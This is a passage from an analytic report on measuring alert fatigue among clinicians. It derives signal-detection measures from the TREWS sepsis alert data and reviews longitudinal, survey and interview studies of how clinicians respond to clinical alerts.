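To calculate d′ for a predictive alert, researchers need data on how clinicians respond to both true and false alerts, which few hospitals publish. *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2021) comes close to reporting these data. The study followed TREWS, the Johns Hopkins sepsis alert, in five hospitals in Maryland and Washington between April 2018 and March 2020. TREWS screened 469,419 emergency visits and hospital stays and flagged 31,591 of them. By the study's reference standard, 9,805 of those screened involved sepsis, and TREWS flagged 8,033 of these (82 percent). The PPV per stay was about 25 percent, well above that of most of the sepsis alerts described earlier.

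TREWS alerts are passive. An icon appears beside the patient's name, and a physician or other clinician qualified to treat the patient can click it to see the reasons for the alert, the estimated risks and the sepsis treatments given so far. Clinicians can then answer a question about whether the patient currently has sepsis, or ignore it. Henry and colleagues call a "not sepsis" answer a dismissal, but in this report it is an override, because the clinician has recorded a judgement.

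Clinicians answered 53 percent of the alerts within 1 hour, 73 percent within 3 hours and 89 percent eventually. They confirmed sepsis in 38 percent of the alerts they answered, and in 71 percent of those for patients later classed as having sepsis. Henry and colleagues say that clinicians in earlier studies of decision support typically responded to 6 to 45 percent of alerts.

The TREWS researchers credit the high response partly to the tool's accuracy and its low number of alerts. The published counts confirm that alerts were few, at about 13 flagged stays per hospital per day. The 1,965 clinicians who used the tool entered an average of 14 answers each over the whole study. This is too few for most of them to have become tired of TREWS, so the study is a better test of how to measure fatigue than of how common it is. Johns Hopkins and two of the researchers also stand to earn money from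 Bayesian Health, the company that licenses the technology, which one of the two founded.

After adjustment for other factors, patients with sepsis had their first antibiotic order 1.85 hours sooner when a clinician confirmed the alert within 3 hours than when the alert was overridden or went unanswered. This suggests that the answers reflected clinicians' real opinions. It is weaker evidence that answering the alert sped up treatment, because a clinician who already believes the patient has sepsis will both confirm the alert and order antibiotics quickly.

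### Calculating d′ and *c* from the TREWS counts

Henry and colleagues do not report d′ or *c*, but both follow from their counts. Subtracting the patients with sepsis from the totals gives the answers to false alerts:

| | Patients with sepsis | Patients without sepsis | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8,033 | 23,558 | 31,591 |
| Answered | 7,603 | 20,640 | 28,243 |
| Accepted | 5,388 | 5,256 | 10,644 |
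| Overridden | 2,215 | 15,384 | 17,599 |
| Accepted, as a share of answered | 70.9% | 25.5% | 37.7% |

Clinicians overrode 62 percent of the alerts they answered, and about seven in eight of those overrides were on patients without sepsis. If they had overridden alerts at random, 73 percent of the overrides would have been on such patients, so the clinicians did better than chance, though the two shares are fairly close.

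*H* is 0.709, with a normal score of 0.55, and *F* is 0.255, with a normal score of −0.66. These derived figures give a d′ of 1.21 and a *c* of 0.06. Under the theory's assumptions, a d′ of 1.21 means that for a random pair of flagged patients, one with sepsis and one without, the clinicians would suspect sepsis more strongly in the patient who had it about 80 percent of the time.

Simple accuracy would not have shown this ability, because the clinicians' answers matched the reference standard for 73.5 percent of alerts, and answering "not sepsis" every time would have matched it for 73.1 percent.

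The calculation leaves out 3,348 alerts that nobody answered. Clinicians left 5 percent of true alerts and 12 percent of false ones unanswered, so the omissions were not random. Counting them all as overrides leaves d′ almost unchanged at 1.20 but raises *c* to 0.16. This choice would matter more for an alert that clinicians seldom answer.

A *c* close to zero may look like perfect balance, but it is not necessarily the best criterion. With *b* and *h* again standing for the benefit and harm of acting, and *p* for the share of alerts that are true, the criterion with the best expected result is

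*c* = ln[(1 − *p*)*h*/(*pb*)]/d′

About 27 percent of the answered TREWS alerts were true. If the benefit were nine times the harm, the best *c* would be about −1, and clinicians should have accepted far more alerts. If benefit and harm were equal, the best *c* would be about 0.8, and they should have accepted fewer. Their actual *c* would be best if the benefit were about two and a half times the harm. But clinicians answered the alerts with a diagnosis, not a decision to treat. A doctor could answer "not sepsis" and still order a blood culture to be safe, so *c* does not measure how cautiously the clinicians treated their patients.

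Published values of d′ and *c* are not always comparable either. Mohan, Switzer and colleagues (2026), in *Development and evaluation of a technology-enhanced simulation to measure physician decision making*, studied how emergency physicians in Pennsylvania decide which injured patients to transfer to a trauma centre. They used log odds instead of normal scores and calculated *c* from the false alarms alone. Their formulas would give a d′ of 1.96 and a *c* of 1.07 for the TREWS counts, so the same clinicians would look more skilled and much more reluctant.

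### Quick answers and late ones

The published counts also allow a separate calculation for each response time:

| Time from alert to answer | True alerts accepted (*H*) | False alerts accepted (*F*) | d′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 hour | 72.8% | 24.3% | 1.30 | 0.04 |
| 1 to 3 hours | 71.8% | 27.2% | 1.18 | 0.02 |
| More than 3 hours | 64.9% | 27.2% | 0.99 | 0.11 |

The late answers distinguished least well between true and false alerts, although those clinicians had more time to examine the patient and wait for test results. This is another reason not to assume that a slow response is a careful one. The late group may contain more of the difficult patients, since clinicians can settle obvious cases at once. Some late answers may also have been entered only to clear the icon, long after the team had decided what to do. Either explanation would produce this pattern without any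 fatigue.

### One average for 1,965 clinicians

The TREWS figures pool the answers of everyone who used the tool, which can make clinicians seem worse at telling true alerts from false ones than they are. Suppose two clinicians each have a d′ of 2. One accepts alerts readily, with a *c* of −1, and accepts 98 percent of true alerts and 50 percent of false ones. The other is strict, with a *c* of 1, and accepts 50 percent of true alerts and 2 percent of false ones. If the two clinicians answer equal numbers of true alerts and equal numbers of false ones, together they accept 74 percent of the true alerts and 26 percent of the false ones. The pooled d′ is 1.28 and the pooled *c* is 0, which are close to the TREWS results but not to either clinician's own values.

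The effect was smaller among the family doctors studied by Kostopoulou and colleagues. Together they urgently referred 46.4 percent of the patients who needed an urgent referral and 22.8 percent of those who did not, which gives a pooled d′ of 0.65. The average of their individual d′ values was 0.77.

Calculating d′ for each clinician would avoid the problem, but most TREWS users gave too few answers. On average, only about four of a clinician's 14 answers concerned patients with sepsis. If a clinician accepts all four, *H* is 100 percent and its normal score is infinite. Kostopoulou and colleagues dealt with such cases by adding 0.5 to every count, which would turn four acceptances out of four into 4.5 out of 5, or 90 percent. Three out of four would become 70 percent, so a single answer would change d′ by about 0.76, more than half the pooled value for all TREWS clinicians. A hospital could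 instead group clinicians by ward or profession, or use a statistical model that estimates each clinician's value partly from the pattern in the whole group.

### Evenings, nights and busy units

Pooled values describe how well clinicians distinguished true from false alerts over two years, but signs of fatigue should appear in the conditions under which clinicians did worse. Henry and colleagues looked for such conditions in two analyses of patients with sepsis. They included only patients who had no antibiotic order before the alert and received antibiotics within 24 hours after it. Clinicians responded to the alert within 3 hours for 3,035 of these 3,775 patients (80 percent).

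The analysis of overrides covered the 2,463 patients with a timely answer who later had a substantial course of antibiotics, usually at least four days. Clinicians had overridden the alert for 712 of them (29 percent). The table gives risk ratios adjusted for the other factors, with 95 percent confidence intervals. A ratio of 1.20 means the response was 20 percent more likely.

| Factor | Answered within 3 hours | Overridden, if answered |
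|---|---|---|
| Many alerts in the unit in the past 24 hours | 0.94 (0.91–0.96) | 1.01 (0.90–1.13) |
| Many new admissions in the past 3 hours | 0.99 (0.96–1.03) | 0.98 (0.86–1.12) |
| Alert between 7 a.m. and 3 p.m. | 1.03 (1.01–1.06) | 1.12 (0.99–1.28) |
| Alert between 3 p.m. and 11 p.m. | 0.98 (0.95–1.00) | 1.20 (1.09–1.33) |
| Alert between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. | 1.01 (0.97–1.04) | 1.19 (1.07–1.36) |
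| Emergency department clinician | 1.22 (1.14–1.32) | 0.47 (0.40–0.54) |
| Clinician had answered an alert in the past 30 days | 1.22 (1.19–1.26) | 0.66 (0.56–0.73) |

After a day with many alerts, which Henry and colleagues had included as a possible sign of alert fatigue, clinicians were slightly less likely to answer a new one in time. The effect is small, equivalent to a fall from 80 to about 75 percent, and "many" could mean as few as three alerts in a unit in a day, which seems too few to exhaust anyone. A day with more sepsis alerts probably also has sicker patients, and the count of new admissions would capture only part of that extra work. Clinicians who did answer on such days were no more likely to override, so the result looks more like delay than careless answers.

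The evening and night results fit fatigue better, because clinicians then overrode more alerts on patients who had sepsis. Henry and colleagues suggest that workload explains this. Emergency departments fill up during the day and stay busy until 2 or 3 a.m., and a clinician under pressure may find it quicker to override an alert than to confirm it and complete the required documentation. New admissions had no effect, which counts slightly against this explanation, though admissions are a crude measure of how busy a department is. Night staff may also know less about the patients they are covering.

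The size of the effect is also uncertain. The ratio for the morning shift is also above 1, but the three shifts cover the whole day, and overrides cannot be more likely in every shift than in the other two. The adjusted ratios must therefore use a baseline other than the remaining two shifts. If all three use the same baseline, overrides of true alerts were only about 7 percent more likely in the evening than in the morning.

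Even if the 20 percent increase were certain, it would not show whether discrimination had fallen, because this analysis left out false alerts. Suppose clinicians override 29 percent of true alerts in the morning and 35 percent in the evening. If they accept 25 percent of false alerts at both times, d′ falls from about 1.2 to 1.1, as it would if they were paying less attention. If their acceptance of false alerts instead falls from 25 to 20 percent, d′ stays the same and *c* rises from about 0.1 to 0.2, meaning they have become stricter with all alerts. The hospitals' logs include responses to false alerts on each shift, so researchers could check whether discrimination or strictness changed.

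Clinicians who had answered an alert in the past 30 days were more likely to answer a new one and less likely to override a true one. This is evidence against desensitisation, which would have the opposite effect. However, the study's definition of experience limits this evidence. A clinician who tired of TREWS and stopped answering its alerts would leave the "recent" group after a month and be counted with clinicians who had never used it. Repeated use could also reflect a liking for the tool, as Henry and colleagues acknowledge. Without data on responses to false alerts, fewer overrides could mean either better judgement or a habit of clicking "sepsis".

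The patient's condition also affected how clinicians responded. Clinicians were 28 percent more likely to override a true alert if the patient had at most one of three common signs (a high lactate level, an abnormal white cell count and an abnormal temperature), and 31 percent less likely if the patient was over 70. These differences would not appear if clinicians closed every alert without looking, so they must have considered at least some alerts before overriding them, though they could still have been wrong to do so. Clinicians were 46 percent more likely to override alerts on patients who were more severely ill in general, possibly because another illness seemed to explain the abnormal results.

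The 712 overrides were also less serious than they may appear, because under the study's selection rules all of these patients received antibiotics within 24 hours of the alert. Some clinicians may have been right to answer "not sepsis" at the time and changed their minds as the patient got worse. The same rules excluded any patient whose sepsis went untreated for more than a day, and a hospital worried about fatigue most needs to find those cases.

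### When treatment decides who had sepsis

All of these figures depend on the reference standard. TREWS researchers classed a patient as having sepsis if the record showed signs and orders indicating suspected infection, and organ failure within 48 hours. The rules allowed for other illnesses that can cause the same abnormal results. Clinicians' own orders therefore helped determine whether their answers were counted as correct.

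As with Sepsis-3, a mistaken override can count as correct if nobody orders a culture or antibiotics. Accepting a false alert can also count as correct if the doctor orders both and the patient's kidneys are failing for another reason, because the patient may then meet the criteria for sepsis. Counting either mistake as correct raises d′.

*Sepsis in silico*, an article on identifying sepsis from electronic records, points out that clinical workflow shapes what these records contain, so they are not an independent account of the patient's illness.

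*Comparison of Automated Sepsis Identification Methods and Electronic Health Record-based Sepsis Phenotyping* (Henry, Hager and colleagues, 2019) tested the reference standard before the TREWS study. When physicians reviewed cases that the standard had identified, they confirmed sepsis in 79 percent. It also produced nearly half as many false-positive cases as Sepsis-3 or the official US quality measure. These are good results for an automated rule, but the physicians were confirming cases that the rule had already found, so their review could not show how many untreated patients it had missed. The researchers also compared the rule with billing codes for sepsis, but these would miss untreated patients too, because a hospital is unlikely to bill for sepsis that nobody diagnosed.

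The TREWS counts can show how much such errors would matter:

| Assumption | *H* | *F* | d′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reference standard is always right | 0.71 | 0.25 | 1.21 | 0.06 |
| 5% of overridden "false" alerts were true | 0.64 | 0.26 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| 10% of overridden "false" alerts were true | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.82 | 0.19 |
| 21% of "true" alerts were false, all of them accepted | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.08 |
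| 21% of "true" alerts were false, all of them overridden | 0.90 | 0.24 | 1.98 | −0.27 |

The 21 percent comes from the cases that reviewing physicians did not confirm, and that error rate may not apply exactly to patients flagged by TREWS. The last two rows are extremes, but they show that errors in the reference standard can also make clinicians look worse than they are. If the clinicians had overridden exactly the patients whom the rule wrongly classed as septic, their discrimination would have been excellent. Timing can also make clinicians look worse, because the reference standard covers the whole stay, while clinicians responding to TREWS were asked whether the patient had sepsis at that moment.

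A constant error would distort the measurement of fatigue less than one that grows as clinicians tire. If fatigue led the TREWS clinicians to override another 500 true alerts, d′ would fall from 1.21 to 1.03 with a perfect reference standard. But if nobody treated those 500 patients and they all dropped out of the sepsis group, d′ would appear to fall only to 1.17. Almost four-fifths of the decline would be hidden, and the hospital might conclude that its clinicians were as alert as before.

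Switching to another automated definition might not help. *Comparison of Sepsis Definitions as Automated Criteria* (2021) applied several common definitions to one population and found low agreement about who had sepsis. *Evaluating the impact of common clinical confounders on performance* (2025) cites the lack of a gold standard for diagnosis as a main reason sepsis is hard to predict in emergency departments.

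Medication alerts have less of this problem because the dose and the patient's kidney function are usually on record before the doctor responds, so signal detection measures should be easier to apply to them. The chart review by Park and colleagues in Seoul gives a rough example. Doctors followed 13 of the 28 alerts that reviewers judged appropriate and 8 of the 348 judged inappropriate. That gives a d′ of about 1.9 and a *c* of about 1.0, which suggests that the doctors could tell the alerts apart fairly well but were very reluctant to accept any. Still, the doctors' responses were not fully independent of the reviewers' standard, because the reviewers called an alert appropriate only if the doctor should have followed it.

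A hospital could check the weakest part of the calculation for sepsis by having physicians review a random sample of overridden alerts on patients who were never classed as septic, without seeing how the clinician answered or what treatment followed. If they found sepsis in 15 of 300 patients, the true rate would probably lie between about 2.5 and 7.5 percent. With the other TREWS counts unchanged, this would put d′ between about 0.9 and 1.1. By repeating the review each year, the hospital could also see whether its clinicians were overlooking more septic patients whom the automated rule had missed.

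## Tracking the same clinicians over time

If fatigue is a decline in response, a single month's override rate can't show whether it has occurred. Suppose the clinicians on a ward overrode 80 percent of their sepsis alerts last month. Fatigue could explain a rise from 60 percent a year earlier, but not a rate that has been 80 percent ever since the alert went live.

To show that clinicians have become less responsive to alerts, researchers need to follow the same clinicians over time. Two override rates measured years apart are more informative than one, but they may describe different people. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* cites a study by Topaz and colleagues in which the override rate for drug allergy alerts at two academic medical centres rose from 83.3 percent in 2004 to 87.6 percent in 2013. In a study by Lin and colleagues, the rate rose from 68.6 percent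 in 2001 to 81.2 percent in 2006. Many of the doctors probably left over those years, and the alert rules may have changed too.

### A sustained fall from a baseline

Ray and colleagues propose measuring alert fatigue as a statistically significant, sustained fall from an established baseline in the rate of appropriate responses, after controlling for other influences on how clinicians respond. The size of the fall would show how severe the fatigue is. An appropriate response may be to accept or override the alert, depending on the patient.

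Invented figures show how the measure would work. Suppose an alert fires 200 times a month on one unit, half of the alerts are true, and reviewers judge every response:

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate responses | 71% | 78% | 84% | 85% | 83% | 82% | 73% | 82% | 77% | 76% | 75% | 74% |

Clinicians were probably still learning to use the alert in months 1 and 2, so a researcher might use months 3 to 5, which averaged 84 percent, as the baseline. The drop in month 7 does not count as sustained, because the rate recovered a month later. In months 10 to 12 the average was 75 percent, 9 points below the baseline. With 600 alerts in each period, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for this drop runs from about 4.5 to 13.5 points. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because answers from the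 same clinician tend to be similar.

The researcher would then check whether something other than the alerts explains the fall. If each nurse had five patients in the baseline months and seven at the end of the year, the extra patients might account for all of it. Ray and colleagues treat workload other than alerts as a rival explanation because they define alert fatigue as the result of excessive or irrelevant alerts. The researcher should therefore not adjust for the number of alerts, because doing so could remove the effect being studied.

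Ray and colleagues call these ideas "hypothetical" and say they need testing. They assume that alerts accumulate over time before causing overload, desensitisation or distrust. To validate the measure, they suggest checking whether declines in appropriate responses correlate with those three mechanisms and with the number and relevance of the alerts.

Another problem is that, when few alerts are true, the measure may not change even if a clinician stops reading them. The careful clinician in the earlier example accepted 10 of 12 true alerts and overrode 78 of 88 false ones. If accepting a true alert and overriding a false one both count as appropriate, 88 of the 100 responses were appropriate. If the same clinician later closed every alert unread, the rate would still be 88 percent, because all 88 false alerts would be overridden. For sepsis alerts, researchers would need to track responses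 to true and false alerts separately.

### A test of overload and desensitisation

The main studies that follow clinicians over time track whether they accept or override alerts, without judging whether those responses were appropriate. Ancker and colleagues used such data to test two explanations for alert fatigue, overload and desensitisation. If overload was the cause, they expected clinicians with more work, more complex patients or more uninformative alerts to accept fewer alerts. If desensitisation was the cause, they expected acceptance of a new alert to peak soon after launch and then fall. Their results favoured overload over desensitisation.

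The 112 clinicians received about 1.6 million alerts between January 2010 and June 2013, of which about 1.27 million were reminders and the rest were medication alerts. A reminder counted as accepted if the clinician clicked "accept" or opened the suggested set of orders. The table shows how acceptance varied with each factor, after adjustment for the others. A ratio of 0.70 means acceptance was 30 percent lower. The 95 percent confidence intervals are in brackets.

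| Factor | Acceptance of reminders | Acceptance of medication alerts |
|---|---|---|
| One more reminder per visit | 0.70 (0.60–0.82) | 1.49 (1.03–2.17) |
| One more medication alert per visit | 1.91 (1.39–2.64) | 1.39 (0.44–4.39) |
| Five-point rise in the percentage of repeats | 0.90 (0.86–0.95) | 0.84 (0.68–1.03) |
| 100 more visits a year | 1.01 (1.00–1.02) | 1.00 (0.97–1.04) |

In one result, clinicians accepted almost twice as many reminders for each additional medication alert per visit, the opposite of the effect expected from overload. Ancker and colleagues suggest that an unmeasured factor, such as patients who take many drugs, may explain this.

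Although the data cover three and a half years, these ratios come from each clinician's average rates, so they mainly show that clinicians who received more reminders per visit accepted a smaller share than their colleagues. This doesn't establish that any clinician's acceptance fell when reminders increased, because the clinicians with more reminders may, for example, have had more patients who refused vaccines.

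Responses to repeated reminders are also hard to interpret. After overriding a reminder, clinicians overrode 87.9 percent of its repeats for the same patient that year, compared with 51.9 percent after accepting it. Habit could explain the difference, but the original reason for overriding the reminder could also still have applied, such as the patient not wanting the test.

The test of desensitisation followed acceptance month by month for 46 clinicians and the six new reminders that had enough data. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one reminder, which recommended flu vaccination for patients over 65. Patients who came late in the flu season were more likely to have had the vaccine elsewhere, which may explain the fall. Acceptance of two other reminders rose slowly for six months and then declined slowly, and the remaining three showed no clear pattern.

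This is only modest evidence against desensitisation. A typical clinician already received more than 4,000 reminders a year, and many clinicians may have become desensitised to reminders before the new ones appeared. Ancker and colleagues acknowledge that this heavy exposure could have hidden an effect.

### When acceptance cannot fall much further

Medication alerts were a poor test of either account because clinicians accepted fewer than 1 percent of them, and more than half of the clinicians typically accepted almost none. Rates this close to zero have little room to fall (a floor effect).

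A typical clinician received about 4,200 reminders a year and accepted about 820. A 10 percent fall in acceptance would mean about 80 fewer acceptances, which is fairly easy to detect. The same relative fall would be harder to detect in a clinician who received 1,000 medication alerts and accepted 4, because acceptances would fall only to 3.6. The estimated effect of repeats was slightly larger for medication alerts than for reminders, but the confidence interval for medication alerts includes no effect.

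A floor effect can also make fatigued clinicians look stable. If a hospital starts measuring after its staff have stopped reading sepsis alerts, acceptance will start low and stay low. Ray and colleagues' measure therefore needs a baseline from before fatigue sets in, which may be impossible to get if years of other alerts have already fatigued the staff.

Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians with an above-average share of repeat reminders accepted 17.0 percent of reminders, compared with 25.4 percent for the others. The lower rate would reflect good judgement if all the additional overrides were of reminders that contained nothing new for the clinician. Ancker and colleagues could not review whether overrides were appropriate, because they had more than a million alerts.

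### A decline over 36 weeks

Embi and Leonard (2012), in *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts*, found that physicians responded to a smaller share of alerts over time. They studied 178 physicians randomly assigned to receive alerts about patients who might be suitable for a clinical trial. Health Data Management's *Study* reports that the response rate fell from about 50 percent at first to 35 percent in week 36.

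The response rate fell by 2.7 percent of its value every two weeks before levelling off. If it had kept falling at that pace, it would have reached about 31 percent by the end of the study. Ancker and colleagues describe the decline as 2.7 percent a week, but a weekly decline of that size would have brought the rate below 20 percent.

Anything else that changed during those 36 weeks could have contributed to this decline, even though physicians were randomly assigned to receive alerts or not. Physicians who received no alerts had no response rate to compare, so the evidence for fatigue is a change within one group over time.

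Fierce Healthcare's *EHR alerts help recruit patients for clinical trials* reports only 907 alerts in total, or about five per physician. That seems too few to have overloaded anyone by themselves, though the physicians may have received many other alerts. Each two-week period had an average of only about 50 alerts, so the physicians who answered near the end may have been different from those who answered at the start.

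Referrals to the trial fell faster than responses, from about 33 to 9 percent. Physicians may have started answering "no" out of habit, or they may have learned which patients did not qualify or would not want to take part. They may also have referred the most suitable patients already. Responses declined more among community physicians than among university physicians, who may have been more interested in research. These explanations are hard to separate without a review of the patients.

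The results do not directly contradict Ancker and colleagues' findings. Doctors may lose interest sooner in trial alerts, which ask them to do something mainly for researchers, than in vaccination reminders, which concern the patient's care.

### Recent alerts and competing alerts

Murad, Tsugawa and colleagues (2022), in *Distinct components of alert fatigue in physicians’ responses*, distinguished the number of reminders a physician had seen in the past 90 days from the number of other reminders that appeared during the same visit. They measured how each kind of exposure affected responses to a single passive alert at UCLA Health in Los Angeles. The alert appeared when a patient's questionnaire answers suggested at least mild depression, and it fired during 55,649 visits to 418 physicians over 41 months.

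Physicians could add a diagnosis, open a link to guidance, or record that they had started treatment, made a referral or had another reason not to act. Any of these counted as a response. The table gives response rates adjusted for characteristics of the physicians and patients:

| Reminders seen in past 90 days | Response to the depression alert | Odds of a response with three or more competing reminders, compared with none |
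|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 125 | 39.3% | No significant difference |
| 125–333 | 42.0% | 30% lower |
| 334–720 | 31.5% | 44% lower |
| More than 720 | 19.8% | No significant difference |

Recent exposure had the larger effect. Competing reminders made a clear difference only to physicians with a moderate number of recent reminders. Murad and colleagues suggest that physicians with few recent reminders could cope with several at once, while those with the most responded so rarely that competing reminders could hardly lower their response rate further. Many physicians in that last group may have almost never responded, even though the group's average response rate of 19.8 percent was well above zero.

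Murad and colleagues found a similar result when they used a model that removed all stable differences between physicians, which means that the same physicians responded less often after periods with more reminders. Ancker and colleagues could not show this by comparing averages. The longer exposure period in Murad and colleagues' study may also help explain why the effect was larger than in the TREWS study, where many alerts in the past day only slightly reduced timely answers.

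The study did not adjust for the date, however, so any other gradual change from mid-2019 could look like an effect of recent reminders. In June 2019 the average number of competing reminders doubled from 0.6 to 1.2 per visit, and responses then declined gradually from between 50 and 60 percent. Murad and colleagues point out that the decline began before the hospital upgraded its record system in November 2019 and before California's Covid shutdown in March 2020. Those events could not have started the decline, but they could have made it steeper.

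Physicians may also respond less because they have learned the information in an alert and no longer need it. Murad and colleagues think fatigue is a better explanation, because responses rose slightly at moderate exposure before falling sharply. But learning could produce the same pattern if physicians found an alert helpful at first and needed it less later. A stronger reason to doubt the learning explanation is that the 90-day count included reminders on every subject, and physicians would not learn about depression from a vaccination reminder.

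The physicians still paid some attention to the alerts. The odds of a response rose by about 5 percent with each additional point on the depression questionnaire, so they were about 60 percent higher for a patient who scored 10 points higher. Murad and colleagues did not report whether this also held for the physicians with the most recent reminders, which would have helped show whether those physicians were still reading the alert.

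### Other causes of a decline

A drop in PPV can lower acceptance even if clinicians behave as before. Suppose they always accept 70 percent of true alerts and 25 percent of false ones. If the PPV falls from 25 to 10 percent, perhaps because a winter virus gives many patients a fever and a fast pulse, overall acceptance falls from 36 to 30 percent. Calculating acceptance separately for true and false alerts removes this effect, provided the alerts in each group are as easy to judge as before.

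Staff turnover can also lower a clinic's response rate without anyone becoming more fatigued, because clinicians differ so much in how often they respond. In Murad and colleagues' study, a quarter of the physicians responded to 7 percent of depression alerts or fewer, and a quarter responded to 72 percent or more. Suppose a clinic has ten physicians who receive equal numbers of alerts. Five respond to 72 percent and five respond to 7 percent. If one of the more responsive physicians leaves and the replacement responds to 7 percent, the clinic's rate falls from 39.5 to 33 percent.

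*Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* (Cha, Jung and colleagues, 2020) avoided this problem by following only doctors who had ordered medication in every month of the study. The researchers tracked 993 doctors at a hospital in Seoul for 18 months after it introduced a new record system with passive medication alerts. They counted an alert as overridden if the doctor did not change the prescription as advised.

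Cha and colleagues used piecewise regression, which estimates from the data when a trend changes and fits separate lines before and after that point. The override rate began to rise faster around month 12. On average, doctors' rates were 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first twelve. Most doctors' rates rose, with the middle half increasing by between 1.5 and 9.3 points.

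Changes in the alerts could explain this rise, but turnover cannot. The number of alerts also rose after the first year, and the supplier updated the alert rules every month. If the additional alerts were less useful, doctors would have had good reason to override more of them. Overrides rose more among trainees and fellows than among senior doctors, which could mean that they tired faster or that their work changed more. Cha and colleagues did not review whether the overrides were appropriate.

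A drawback of following a fixed group is that it leaves out everyone who quits. If the most exhausted clinicians are the most likely to leave, the results will understate fatigue.

Seasonal changes affect both patients and staff. Embi and Leonard's study lasted less than a year, so it could not separate a lasting decline from a seasonal one. In the invented monthly figures, the baseline and the final months also fall in different seasons. A hospital could compare the same months in successive years, or compare its units with similar units where the alert is new.

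### Learning and fatigue

Clinicians may also accept fewer alerts because they have correctly learned that the alerts are often wrong. Ancker and colleagues mention probability matching as a possible explanation for their results. This learning is the hardest alternative explanation to separate from fatigue because both develop through repeated exposure to poor alerts.

Responses to true alerts can help distinguish them. Suppose a group of clinicians receives 100 true and 300 false alerts a year. In the second year, their overall acceptance falls from 36 to 26 percent. The table shows three ways this could happen:

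| | True alerts accepted, of 100 | False alerts accepted, of 300 | d′ | Appropriate responses, of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 70 | 75 | 1.2 | 295 |
| Second year, better at spotting false alerts | 70 | 35 | 1.7 | 335 |
| Second year, stricter with all alerts | 58 | 47 | 1.2 | 311 |
| Second year, closing 28% of alerts unread | 51 | 54 | 0.9 | 297 |

If acceptance falls only for false alerts, the clinicians have learned to recognise them, and patients with sepsis are no worse off. If acceptance of true alerts falls too, that suggests fatigue, especially if d′ also falls. If d′ stays the same, the clinicians may only have become stricter about which alerts they accept, but they will still override more alerts for patients with sepsis.

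Ray and colleagues' measure would not detect the fatigue in the last row if it pooled all the alerts. The clinicians accepted 19 fewer true alerts but also 21 fewer false ones, so the number of appropriate responses rose from 295 to 297.

Clinicians can start accepting fewer true alerts for harmless reasons. For example, nurses who have learned to recognise early sepsis may call a doctor before the alert fires and then override it as redundant.

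A reference standard that misses untreated patients can hide much of a fall in d′, as the TREWS counts showed. Clinicians who were closing alerts unread might then seem only to have become stricter.

The comparison also needs many true alerts. A hospital would need about 350 in the baseline period and another 350 later to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in acceptance from 70 to 60 percent. The hospitals in the TREWS study averaged about 67 true alerts a month each, so a hospital with that rate would need more than five months for each period. Each clinician receives far too few alerts to be measured individually, but researchers can give each one a separate baseline in a statistical model and estimate the average change across the group.

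## Surveys, interviews, observation and simulation

Researchers can ask clinicians about alerts, or watch them respond, to learn whether they read an alert and why they declined it. A San Diego nurse who receives fewer than two sepsis alerts a month generates too few clicks to show how the nurse handles them, but could explain a single response in a minute. However, people forget, guess at their reasons and may not want to admit carelessness, and they cannot report an alert they never noticed.

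### Asking about one alert at a time

Clinicians probably remember an alert best soon after it fires. In *Clinician Perception of a Machine Learning-Based Early Warning System*, Ginestra, Giannini and Schweickert (2019) surveyed staff about Early Warning System 2.0, the Pennsylvania sepsis alert whose silent and live periods Giannini and colleagues compared. For six weeks in late 2016, about five months after the alert went live, they sent separate surveys to the patient's nurse and a provider (a physician or advanced practitioner) within 6 hours of each alert and again after 48 hours.

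| | Nurses | Providers |
|---|---|---|
| Responses, for 362 alerts | 180 (50%) | 107 (30%) |
| Found the alert helpful at 6 hours | 42% | 16% |
| Said the alert changed the patient's management | 30% | 9% |

The low response rates leave a lot of uncertainty. If 42 percent of the 180 nurses, or about 76, found the alert helpful, nurses might have found anywhere from 21 to 71 percent of the 362 alerts helpful, depending on what those who did not respond thought. Staff who are tired of messages are probably also less likely to answer a survey about one.

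Giannini and colleagues' comparison gives a rough check on these answers. Live alerts raised the use of any one test or treatment by at most about 4 percentage points, so the providers' 9 percent seems plausible. The nurses' 30 percent is much higher, but a nurse who checked a patient more often could fairly report a change in management that would not appear in a count of orders.

Poor opinions of an alert do not necessarily mean the model is poor. *Clinician perception of the effectiveness of an automated early warning system*, a conference abstract on the survey, reports a positive likelihood ratio of 13 for the model, meaning that patients who developed severe sepsis were 13 times as likely to trigger the alert as those who did not. Even so, if 3 percent of patients developed severe sepsis, only about 29 percent of alerts would be correct.

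### Reasons behind an override

Interviews collect fuller answers from fewer people. Newton and colleagues interviewed 20 junior doctors, who gave several reasons for overriding medication and care alerts that had little to do with being tired of them. Sometimes a senior doctor had told them to prescribe the drug, and sometimes the junior doctors did not know how to answer. One said, "So you just choose something that makes sense." When an alert went to a whole team, each doctor could assume that a colleague would deal with it.

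New doctors also learned from watching colleagues click through alerts and complain about them. A doctor who copies this behaviour in the first week overrides alerts before overload or desensitisation has had time to develop. A study that followed the doctor from that week would find a high override rate but no decline in the doctor's response to alerts.

The doctors said their fatigue came and went. It was worse on busy ward rounds, on night shifts covering several wards and at the end of a shift. Some also had trouble at the start of a shift, when they did not yet know enough about the patients to respond properly. A high override rate in the first hour could therefore come from missing information, which a better handover might fix.

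Doctors' alert fatigue also depended on what they expected from the alerts. Some felt little fatigue from alerts they did not rely on. Others did not mind alerts about their own responsibilities, such as discharge medications, even when they often overrode these alerts.

For the *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, Khan and Schnipper interviewed 22 people at Brigham and Women's Hospital, including 15 who received alerts. The recipients rarely found sepsis alerts accurate or informative. One clinician, for example, had never caught a new case of sepsis because of an alert.

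Such a memory can be honest and still be weak evidence about whether the alert ever works. Suppose 12 percent of alerts are true, and a quarter of the true ones arrive before anyone has begun to respond, as in the Michigan data. Only 3 percent of alerts would then reveal a new case, and 54 percent of clinicians who had each seen 20 alerts would never have seen such an alert (0.97 to the power of 20).

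The same recipients thought that an alert for something as serious as sepsis should miss very few cases, even if that meant false alerts. Their complaint may therefore have been partly about redundancy. One proposed remedy was to stop the sepsis alert once someone had ordered a blood culture or a lactate test.

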